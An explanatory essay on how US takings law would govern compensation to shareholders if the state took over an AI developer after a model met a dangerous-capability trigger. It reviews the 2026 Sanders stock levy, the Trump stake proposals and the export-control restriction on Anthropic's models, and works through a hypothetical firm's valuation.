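# Paying the shareholders if the state takes over an AI developer

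## What conditional nationalization is and why its price is disputed

Conditional nationalization is a state takeover of a company that happens only if a condition set in advance is met. Writers on AI policy discuss it for AI developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The condition, or trigger, is usually a measured capability of a model, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help or making biological weapons much easier to build. Once a model meets the trigger, the law allows or obliges the state to take control of the company, and the owners will want to know what compensation they will get.

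Nationalization ordinarily means moving a private company into state ownership, whether the owners agree to sell or a statute compels them. People who write about AI often use the word more loosely, and formal seizure is the far end of a range, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Governments can license computing power, demand priority access to models or delay a release before they own anything. In June 2026, for example, the US government exercised considerable control without any shares changing hands when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a reported way around its safeguards.

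A share is a unit of ownership, so somebody who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it. They normally get a tenth of any dividend and a tenth of the votes, though founders often keep special shares with extra votes. A listed company's worth is usually given as its market capitalization, which is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. A company whose shares do not trade on an exchange has no daily price, so people go by what investors paid in its last funding round. The figure of $852bn for OpenAI in March 2026 comes from such a round. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes it from the broadcaster CNBC.

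Compensation is what the state pays owners for what it takes from them. It differs from a purchase price because the owners cannot refuse to sell, so a legislature or a court may have to set the amount that would otherwise be negotiated. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts normally measure this by fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash, with neither under pressure to deal. That value depends on the valuation date, the day as of which the company is valued, and a trigger is the kind of event that can make a company worth far more from one day to the next.

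There is no agreement on what should trigger nationalization. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model that crosses a recognized threshold in areas such as hacking or biology, a major training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It regards Anthropic's Mythos, which the company held back from general release because of its hacking abilities, as an early version of the capability trigger. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, though the Cairo Review reads this as a sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the "tripwire capabilities"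 in developers' own safety frameworks, which can halt development or lead to a report to the authorities, and notes that the companies do not always define them well. Loose definitions would cause more trouble in a nationalization law than in a safety policy, because they would invite lawsuits over who owns the company.

### The proposals and events of 2026

Four episodes brought state ownership or control of AI developers into ordinary American politics in 2026. They differ a good deal in what would be paid and to whom.

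Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the most detailed proposal. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The company could pay the tax only in its own newly issued shares, and the Treasury would have to end up with half of the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, explains that a company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, for a total of 200. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company.

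A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on each company's board. With half the votes, it could block an ordinary resolution but not pass one alone. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the valuations of the time, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

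The bill's tax section gives existing shareholders nothing in return. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) think the levy would probably breach the Takings Clause whatever Congress called it.

According to the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would fall due 90 days after enactment for companies already above the $200 million revenue threshold, and within 90 days for any company that crosses it later. The takeover of half the company is therefore also conditional, but it depends on revenue, which accountants can measure, rather than on danger.

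The bill has not advanced. The Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, showed no further action as of August. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which improves the prospects of Sanders's AI bills in general, but he has promised to bring back a different bill in January. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this other bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and mentions the stock plan only as something he proposed in the summer.

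President Trump's version has no written text. On June 5 he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Five days later he promised a meeting with "12 or 15 executives" about "giving back something to the public", according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Techdirt. His administration has sought stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, by Huddleston and DeHaven's count, and it holds one in Intel. But the government had no obvious place to put shares in AI companies. Trump ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and as of June 2026 the government had not set one up, according to Columbia Gorge News.

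It is unclear whether Trump would pay for the shares. Lichtenberg raises the prospect of a giant taxpayer investment, in which case the Treasury would buy them. But Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* reports that Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon indicated that the mechanism would be voluntary. On balance, the reports suggest that the shares would be a gift.

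OpenAI's own offer fits that reading. On July 2 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, a story carried by BNN Bloomberg as *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading developers to do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). At the March valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $42.6bn, and the government would pay nothing for it. As of July the proposal was only under discussion. A company that gives shares away has no claim to compensation, at least on paper. Huddleston and DeHaven question how voluntary such a deal could be when the government also awards the contracts and enforces the antitrust laws.

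The fourth episode concerned use rather than ownership. Anthropic had deployed its model Claude in classified settings but barred its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon objected to those limits and threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the act lets the executive compel private companies to accept contracts necessary to the national defense, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. She thinks that, read literally, it could let the government monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training. That would come close to nationalization without being called that, though the feasibility of such measures is contested. In the end the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the dispute went to court.

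Under a compelled contract, the state would pay the company for its work, and the shareholders would keep their shares and receive nothing directly. A federal purchase of stakes, if that is what Trump has in mind, is therefore the only one of these plans in which the state would pay for shares. None of the plans settles what the state would owe if it took a whole company against the owners' will. The Cairo Review names compensation first among the questions that would make a direct takeover hard to carry out quickly.

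### Five moments at which the state could fix the price

Suppose Congress passed a law letting the government take over an AI developer once a model reaches some dangerous capability. Events would then happen in roughly this order, and the law could set the company's price as of the date of any of them.

1. Congress passes the trigger law. The capability does not exist yet, and investors learn on what terms they might lose the company.
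2. A model reaches the capability. The developer's engineers may be the only people who know.
3. A public body declares that the model has met the trigger. Now everybody knows.
4. Control passes to the state, either because the shares change hands or because officials take over the running of the company.
5. The state and the former owners settle the payment, by agreement or at the end of a court case that may take years.

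These moments can be months apart. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that new capabilities sometimes surprise even the people who build a model, and that the technical teams will be the first to see them. A model could reach the capability in March and the declaration might not come until June, while people who know trade shares with people who don't. The engineers may also disagree about when the model reached the capability, since one that emerges gradually and is loosely defined has no obvious start date. The declaration has a definite date, but the government, which is also the buyer, chooses it.

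The gap between declaration and takeover might be short in an emergency, but even a simple transfer of shares might take as long as the 90 days in the Sanders levy. By the day of settlement, the state may have run the company for years or switched off the model that made it valuable, so a price set then would partly reflect the state's own management.

### Firm F

A hypothetical company shows how much the date matters. Firm F is an AI developer with 10 billion shares trading at $100 each, so its market capitalization is $1,000bn. There is an 80% chance that none of its models meets the trigger within a year, in which case disappointed investors will value the company at $800bn. There is a 20% chance that one does, in which case the company would be worth $1,800bn if the state left it private.

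| Outcome within the year | Chance | Value of Firm F | Value of one share | Chance × company value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the trigger | 80% | $800bn | $80 | $640bn |
| Meets the trigger and stays private | 20% | $1,800bn | $180 | $360bn |
| Average, which is today's value | | $1,000bn | $100 | $1,000bn |

Weighting each outcome by its chance gives an average of 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 1,800 = 640 + 360 = 1,000. The example leaves out interest and any extra return investors want for bearing risk. It also assumes everyone agrees on the odds and nobody yet expects a takeover. With those simplifications, $100 is a fair price for a share today, even though no share will be worth $100 at the end of the year.

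Suppose a model meets the trigger and the state takes over the company. The pre-trigger value, what the company was worth before the trigger, is $1,000bn. The trigger-date value, what it would be worth in private hands once a model has met the trigger, is $1,800bn. The choice between them changes what shareholders are paid by $80 a share, or $800bn in total, which is nearly as much as investors thought OpenAI was worth in March 2026.

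The government can point out that no holder could have sold for more than $100 the day before the news. The holders can answer that $36 of the $100 they paid was for the chance of $180 (0.2 × 180), and that they carried the much larger risk of ending up with $80.

The share price alone does not show what Firm F is worth. While only the engineers know about the new model, the shares still trade at around $100, although the company is already worth $1,800bn to anyone who has seen the test results. After the declaration the price is no better guide, because a buyer who expects the state to take the shares next month will pay roughly what he expects the state to pay him. Whether the law sets compensation at $100 or $180 a share, the shares will trade near that figure. A valuer therefore has to estimate Firm F's trigger-date value as if the company were going to stay in private hands.

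## When state control of an AI developer counts as a taking

Firm F's shareholders have a constitutional claim to compensation only if the state has taken something from them. Many government actions could cost an AI developer's owners a lot of money without being takings, and some that cost them fairly little would be takings. Whether an action is a taking depends on how courts read this clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation."

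### The words of the clause

"Private property" covers more than land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal scheme that required California raisin growers to give part of their crop to a government committee for free, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. When the Horne family refused, the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. An appeals court upheld the scheme, partly because it read the clause as protecting personal property less than land. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the government has the same duty to pay when it takes a car as when it takes a home. Shares are also personal property, and nobody debating the Sanders bill seems to doubt that the clause protects them.

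"Taken" originally meant that the government acquired the property for itself. In 1922 the Supreme Court added that a restriction on use can also be a taking if it goes "too far", and judges have been trying to define that limit since.

The Supreme Court has read "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), a Connecticut city took people's houses for private redevelopment that it hoped would bring jobs and tax revenue, and five of the nine justices accepted this as a public use. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the government must actually use the property or give the public a legal right to use it, a view he repeated in *Horne*. A state that took over an AI developer and ran it for defense or public safety would satisfy either reading. If it seized the company to pass it to a more cautious private rival, it would probably need the majority's reading.

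The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for takings rather than forbidding them, so an owner normally cannot block a lawful taking and has to sue for the money, usually in the Court of Federal Claims. Compensation is meant to leave the owner exactly as well off financially as if the state had taken nothing. The Supreme Court normally defines "just compensation" as "the market value of the property at the time of the taking". Read literally, this would mean valuing Firm F on the day control passes, after the trigger, which is the date its shareholders would choose.

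### Appropriation and regulation

*Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) arose from a New York law that made landlords let a cable company attach its equipment to their buildings. The equipment on Jean Loretto's roof took up very little room, and she could still rent out her apartments. The Court nevertheless held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, even if it is small and serves a useful purpose. Lawyers call this a per se taking. Once the owner shows that the government has occupied or acquired the property, the two sides can dispute only the amount of compensation.

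The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to movable goods in *Horne*, because title to the raisins passed from the growers to the committee. The growers kept a claim on any money left after the committee sold the raisins and covered its costs, but in one of the two years nothing was left. The Court said that such money could at most count towards compensation and did not mean there had been no taking.

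Courts treat restrictions on use far more leniently. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the owners of Grand Central Terminal challenged a city landmarks law that had stopped them from building an office tower on top of it, and lost. In such cases, a court weighs how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets reasonable "investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. The expectations factor asks whether an investor could reasonably have relied on the rules staying the same. The character factor has something to do with how closely the action resembles a seizure, though Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls its meaning "often mysterious". The Supreme Court has never fixed how much each factor counts, and owners usually lose.

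David Lucas bought two beachfront lots for $975,000, and South Carolina then barred him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, without any weighing of factors, unless existing property or nuisance law already ruled out the use. That exception is clearly relevant to a dangerous model. An AI developer cannot count on the rule anyway, because the Court also said that owners of personal property ought to know that a new regulation might make it worthless.

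Two acts that cost an owner the same amount can therefore have different legal results. The *Horne* majority accepted that a limit on production might hurt a grower as much as losing the raisins. An order never to run Firm F's new model could destroy $800bn of value, yet the shareholders would have to argue for compensation under three vague factors. If the government instead seized one of the firm's data centers, it would automatically have to pay.

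The distinction between restriction and seizure also determines how much advance notice weakens the shareholders' case. Suppose Congress passes a trigger law years ahead, and everyone who buys shares in Firm F afterwards knows about it. That knowledge would weaken their case against a restriction, since they could hardly have expected to escape regulation, but it would do much less to excuse an outright seizure. In *Loretto* the Court said that a state cannot make a landlord's right to rent out property conditional on giving up compensation for an occupation. In *Horne* it said that people do not expect the government to take their property, even if they expect it to regulate that property. On that reasoning, announcing a seizure in advance would not by itself free Congress from having to compensate Firm F's shareholders.

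### What an AI developer owns

The shareholders own the shares, while the company owns its buildings, chips, cash and contracts. These are all ordinary property. The most valuable thing in the business may be the model weights, the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Model weights are a poor fit for copyright and patent law. Musser explains that a mathematical process produces them, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. A patent needs an invention specific enough to describe in an application, and a new algorithm may be too abstract to qualify. Besides, most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. That leaves trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as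 the owner takes care to keep it secret. Trade secrets have counted as property under the Takings Clause since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984.

It is less clear whether the Constitution requires the government to pay for using patents. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that a patent owner has no constitutional claim when the government infringes, and a 2018 decision in which the U.S. Supreme Court called patents "public franchises". Yet in *Horne* the Court quoted with approval an 1882 opinion that the government can no more use a patented invention without paying than it can use private land.

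The dispute has limited practical effect because Congress has given patent owners a statutory claim. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a patent owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" if the government, or a contractor acting for it with its consent, uses the invention without a licence. The owner cannot get an order to stop the use, so the section works rather like a compulsory licence. It also covers copyright but not trade secrets, so a claim for the weights would have to rest mainly on the Constitution.

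### Seizing all the stock

A statute that transferred all 10 billion shares of Firm F to the Treasury would be a per se taking under *Horne*, however urgent the reason, because the government would acquire title to private property. Congress could try cancelling the old shares and issuing new ones to the government instead, but the shareholders would still lose everything. A court would be very unlikely to treat the two methods differently, so the only dispute would be over how much the government owed the shareholders.

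### A 50% stock levy that Congress calls a tax

The Sanders bill is a harder case because existing shareholders would keep their shares, but new shares would dilute their stakes. If Firm F stayed worth $1,000bn, each share would fall from $100 to $50, and existing shareholders would lose a total of $500bn.

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that this is plainly a taking, because stock is private property and the clause applies, at the very least, to outright confiscation. Taking only half the stock would still be a taking, just as seizing half of somebody's house would be, and in *Loretto* a small piece of roof was enough. Calling it a tax doesn't change that. If it did, the government could take a whole house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use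 rights. Somin accepts that the line between taxes and takings can be unclear, but he puts this levy well on the taking side, largely because Sanders openly wants control, and control over how property is used is a central part of owning it.

The bill before the U.S. Senate is meant to give the government a say in how the company is run, whereas an ordinary tax only raises money. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the fund's votes as a way to block decisions that hurt Americans. The bill would even let the fund's directors pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety against the financial interests of the company and its other owners, without any liability.

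In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the article behind the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz make the best case for calling it a tax. Every tax takes private property without paying its market value, and the Constitution gives Congress a very broad power to tax. They add that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones but does not confiscate them. Americans have also long paid some taxes in things other than money. Bearer-Friend's *Tax Without Cash* includes examples such as a used flatbed truck handed over for federal income tax and a few hours a month answering the phones at city hall for local property tax.

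In their LPE Project defense of the bill, the two professors rely mainly on *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), a U.S. Supreme Court case about oyster shells. Maryland required oyster packers to take out a $25 licence and give the state 10% of their empty shells, or the equivalent in money if the state preferred. The state put the shells back on the oyster beds, where young oysters need them to grow. A packing firm claimed that this was a taking and lost. The Court reasoned that Maryland could have demanded the same sum in cash, so paying in shells made no real difference to the packer. The professors say that a tax paid in corporate stock "readily fits within this paradigm".

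I don't think it fits so readily.

The Maryland packers conceded that the state could tax their trade, and in *Horne* the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the case further by noting that wild oysters already belonged to the state. The Sanders bill calls AI "a public resource", perhaps to make a similar argument, but no law has ever treated the shares of an AI company as state property.

The levy also has no cash equivalent. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see fungibility, the interchangeability of units, as the biggest hurdle. Under the test they use, a general liability to pay money is a tax, and a demand for a specific, non-fungible asset is a taking. They take this test from *Drawing the Line Between Taxes and Takings* (Kades 2002), which draws it from a 1998 Supreme Court case. Publicly traded stock is close to cash for many purposes, but a block of votes large enough to elect half the board is not,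 especially in a company whose shares do not trade.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also consider it unsettled whether Congress must state the tax in dollars, even if it accepts payment in something else. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a government collecting a tax debt may not keep property worth more than the debt. The Sanders bill sets the tax at half of the company, so there is no separate debt to compare with what the Treasury receives. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, a company that failed to hand over the shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty.

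Glogower (2024) offers a more general way to tell taxes from takings. An exaction looks more like a taking if it falls on a particular person instead of a broad group, if it attaches to a particular piece of property, and if the government earmarks it for a particular use. The Sanders levy is a mixed case by these standards, because it applies to every company above a revenue threshold and would fund payments to the whole population, but demands one specific kind of property. A trigger law that took half of whichever single company first built a dangerous model would look much more like a taking.

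*Horne* gives defenders of the levy one good argument. The Court considered the means the government used as well as the economic result, and the levy transfers no existing shares. But the same argument would allow any amount of dilution. If Firm F had to issue 990 billion new shares to the Treasury, the old holders would keep all their shares but own only 1% of the company. A court that considered this a taking would have to decide how much dilution amounts to one, and half of the company, with voting rights, seems more than enough. On balance, Somin has the stronger argument about the bill as drafted, though no court has ruled on it. A moderate tax assessed in dollars, which companies could pay in cash or shares, would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

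If a court accepted that the levy is a tax, another problem would arise. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion "direct" taxes among the states by population, which would be close to impossible for a levy on a few companies. TaxProf Blog's *Wealth Taxes Under The Constitution* summarizes an article by David Schizer and Steven Calabresi arguing that a wealth tax is direct in this sense. The Sanders bill calls its levy an excise, which needs no apportionment, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that in economic effect it looks more like a property tax. Brooks and Gamage are less worried about the risk. In *Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, they propose fallback provisions that would turn a wealth tax into an apportioned one if the Supreme Court requires it, with rebates to poorer states to even out the burden.

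### Officials running the company for a while

The government might leave a developer's ownership unchanged and put its own people in charge until the danger passes. It did something similar in 1943, when President Roosevelt ordered the secretary of the interior to take possession of most of the country's coal mines to avert a national strike. The managers stayed on as agents of the government, which required every mine to fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property". The government controlled one of the mines, owned by the Pewee Coal Company, for about five and a half months.

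Pewee sued for its operating losses. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that there had been a taking, but they split over what the government owed. The mine had lost $36,128.96 while under government control. A lower court had awarded only $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation. That part was mostly extra payments to the miners that a wartime labor board had called for. Five justices upheld the award, for two different reasons.

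Justice Black, writing for four justices, thought that whoever takes over a business gets its profits and bears its losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Pewee received only $2,241.26 because it had not appealed for the rest. Justice Reed supplied the fifth vote on the narrower ground that the government owes only for losses that its own acts cause. He worried about how much the government would owe for taking over railroads and mines that had been losing money for years. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing because Pewee had not proved that it would have done better on its own.

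Those differences could be worth billions to an AI developer. Suppose officials run Firm F for six months, during which it loses $6bn, and that it would have lost $4bn under its own management. Black would make the government pay the full $6bn, and Reed only the extra $2bn. The dissenters would want proof that government control caused the extra loss. If the company was profitable, its owners would be more likely to ask for the reasonable value of its use over the six months, which Black called the ordinary measure of compensation. Reed thought the market value of such temporary use was too uncertain to be of much help, even for railroads and laundries.

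The government can avoid most of this liability by giving orders without taking possession. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to the war effort, but it never occupied them. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the U.S. Supreme Court found no taking. An order to stop a training run or withdraw a model resembles the order to the gold mines, as does the temporary restriction on Fable 5 in June 2026. If officials sit in the company's offices and direct its staff, the case is closer to that of the seized coal mines. Between the two, a government has a lot of room to exert control without announcing a seizure.

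### Compelled access to model weights

A demand for access to weights could mean several things. If inspectors examine a model on the company's own computers and keep what they learn confidential, the company keeps its trade secret and can continue its business. It could then complain only that the state had restricted it, and that complaint would probably fail.

Publishing the weights would destroy the trade secret. The nearest precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. Musser describes it as the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought disclosure destroyed the property completely, while the other thought the total-loss rule applies only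 to land and instead found a taking under the *Penn Central* factors.

Elon Musk's xAI has tried a similar argument against a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that it will succeed. A company can say in general terms that it filters its data without revealing how, and xAI could hardly have relied on a new industry staying unregulated. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the summary threatened any actual secret. xAI appealed. A model's weights are very different from a summary, because anyone who has them has the product.

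The hardest and most likely case is one in which the government copies the weights, keeps them secret and runs the model for its own purposes. The company still has its copy and can go on selling access, so in one sense it has lost nothing, and Hattingh notes that per se claims have traditionally involved tangible things. But the government would be using private property that it would otherwise have to license, and the Court's comparison of patents with land suggests that it should pay for that use. A licence fee would be a sensible measure of compensation. No court has decided whether copying model weights in this way is a taking, and a company whose best customer is the government might prefer not to sue.

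### Licences and their conditions

A law requiring a licence to train or release powerful models would not by itself be a taking. If a regulator refused the licence, the company could bring a *Penn Central* claim, but it would have to show a severe loss across its business, not just the loss of one model. It would also have to explain why it had expected to sell such a dangerous product without permission.

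The more serious legal problem is what the state may demand in return for the licence. In *Horne* the government argued that the growers had chosen to sell raisins and could have sold their grapes for wine instead. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand a share of the crop, though it limited this holding with the words "at least in this case". Wake (2020), a lawyer for a small-business group, reads the decision as a general bar on making people hand over goods, money or other assets for the right to trade.

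The Court did leave room for conditions on selling dangerous products, since it distinguished *Monsanto*, where pesticide makers had to disclose safety data to get a permit. The government would probably argue that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon is more like a pesticide than a raisin. That seems right, and it would support requiring companies to share test results or submit to inspection. It would be much harder to justify a licence that makes a company surrender half its equity without compensation when a model meets the trigger, because taking the shares, unlike collecting the data in *Monsanto*, would not help the government learn whether the product is safe.

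### Seizure without legal authority

A claim for compensation normally assumes that the government had the power to take the property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on and manage the mills for the United States, as the coal managers had done. The companies asked the courts to stop the seizure rather than waiting to claim compensation, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled for them by six to three. No statute authorized the seizure, so the mills went back to their owners.

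The government had argued that the companies should sue for compensation later. The majority replied that earlier cases made it doubtful whether the companies could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. Justice Douglas added that only Congress can raise the money to pay for a seizure, so only Congress can authorize one. That would be an obstacle for a president who wanted to take over Firm F, since no department has $1,000bn available.

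At the time, two statutes, including the original Defense Production Act, let the president take property under certain conditions. The government admitted it had not met them. A trigger law would work the same way. If officials moved against Firm F before a model had clearly met the trigger, its owners could sue to keep the company instead of arguing over its price.

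## Whether the state must pay for a system too dangerous to release

Suppose a model has clearly met the trigger and officials take over Firm F with full legal authority. The government could still argue that it owes the shareholders little or nothing for the model:

1. Owning something has never included a right to endanger the public with it.
2. Nobody can safely release a model that has met the trigger.
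3. A ban on releasing the model therefore takes nothing from the company.
4. If the state then acquires the model, it owes only what a product nobody may sell is worth.

Courts have accepted the opening claim for well over a century. The conclusion is much weaker, mainly because a state that runs the model gains something it would otherwise have to buy.

### Bans on harmful uses

In the 1880s Kansas outlawed brewing beer. Peter Mugler owned a building worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 as anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state did not owe him for the loss, because banning a harmful use is not "an appropriation of property for the public benefit".

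In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down their red cedars because the trees could host a fungus that did them little harm but ruined nearby apple orchards. The owners, who had done nothing wrong, got $100 towards the cost of felling and could keep the timber, but got nothing for the loss of the standing trees. The Court decided that Virginia could sacrifice the cedars to save a crop worth more to the public. Following every safety rule would therefore do little to help an AI developer's claim for compensation.

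*Lucas*, the 1992 case about beachfront lots, made it harder for a state to avoid paying by arguing that a ban prevents harm. The Court worried that a legislature can describe almost any restriction that way, so the legislature's word is not enough to excuse the state from paying for a total ban. The exception is for uses that existing law already ruled out, and it can apply even if the danger was discovered recently. One of the Court's examples was a nuclear plant whose owner has to remove it after somebody finds that it sits on an earthquake fault. A dangerous capability that emerges in training is similar, since the owner learns of it only after spending the money.

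The nearest precedent for an AI developer is a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant that never opened. Allied-General Nuclear Services started building it at Barnwell, South Carolina, in 1971 to recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Plutonium can also be used in bombs. In 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped considering most licence applications for it. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the owners did not pursue their licence. They sued the government for $500 million, according to Judge Yannello's opinion in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

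They lost, and in 1988 they lost their appeal in the Federal Circuit, which would also hear an appeal over Firm F. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), the judges ruled against them because nobody has a right to use property in a way that injures public safety. Government employees had encouraged the company to build, but this did not sway the judges.

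The ruling had a second, independent basis. A statute already required a licence to run such a plant, and required the commission to refuse one if operation would harm the common defense. The company had asked to continue building during an environmental review, and the commission had agreed on condition that the company bore the risk. Firm F's investors would be in that position only if a trigger law or licensing law was in force when they invested. Without one, the government would have to rely on the danger alone.

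### How dangerous is too dangerous?

Whether a model is safe to release is harder to determine than whether a brewery makes beer, because it depends on who will use the model, what safeguards it has and what rival models can already do. The US government had to make that judgment about two commercial models in June 2026, and it changed its position in less than three weeks.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a licence to give them access. The company could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government was reportedly worried that people could bypass Fable's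 safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any workaround. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives took a similar view in an open letter. One signatory pointed out that defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own code. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

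On June 26 the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including organizations that run critical infrastructure. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases models (Cybersecurity News, 2026). The department reserved the right to bring the controls back. Fable 5 was available again from July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

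A model that is too dangerous to release to the public may still have customers among power companies, security firms and government agencies. It may also become safe enough for wider sale once the developer improves its safeguards. A valuer who assumed that nobody could ever sell it would therefore probably set the price too low.

### Did anyone ask for compensation?

There is no report that Anthropic asked the government for compensation over the June order. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Legion makes software for lawyers, and its Canadian developers, who work from Canada, had lost access to the models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on it, but mentions no claim for money. Legion dropped the case once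 the models were back, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Anthropic would have had difficulty winning compensation. The government acquired nothing, so the company would have needed to show that a temporary restriction went too far. Compensation might also have been the wrong remedy to seek. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as releasing its technology, since the user never sees the weights or the source code. If the department had no power to issue the order, the natural remedy was to have a court cancel it, as the steel companies did with Truman's seizure.

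No court ruled on the matter, so the episode did not settle whether a developer has a legal right to sell its models. But it showed that such a right would offer little protection in practice. Commerce already sends such private letters fairly often to chip exporters, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic complied the same day and sent technical staff to Washington to argue its case. It also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process, so it could hardly claim an unlimited right to sell.

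Investors have had warning too. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing includes government action among the risks to its revenue. Anyone who buys the shares now would struggle to argue that a ban on a dangerous model was a surprise.

### Emergencies

Besides nuisance law, the government could rely on the principle that officials can sometimes destroy private property in an emergency, without paying for it, to save lives or other property. Musser suggests that courts might extend this principle to some AI rules, though only litigation would show how far.

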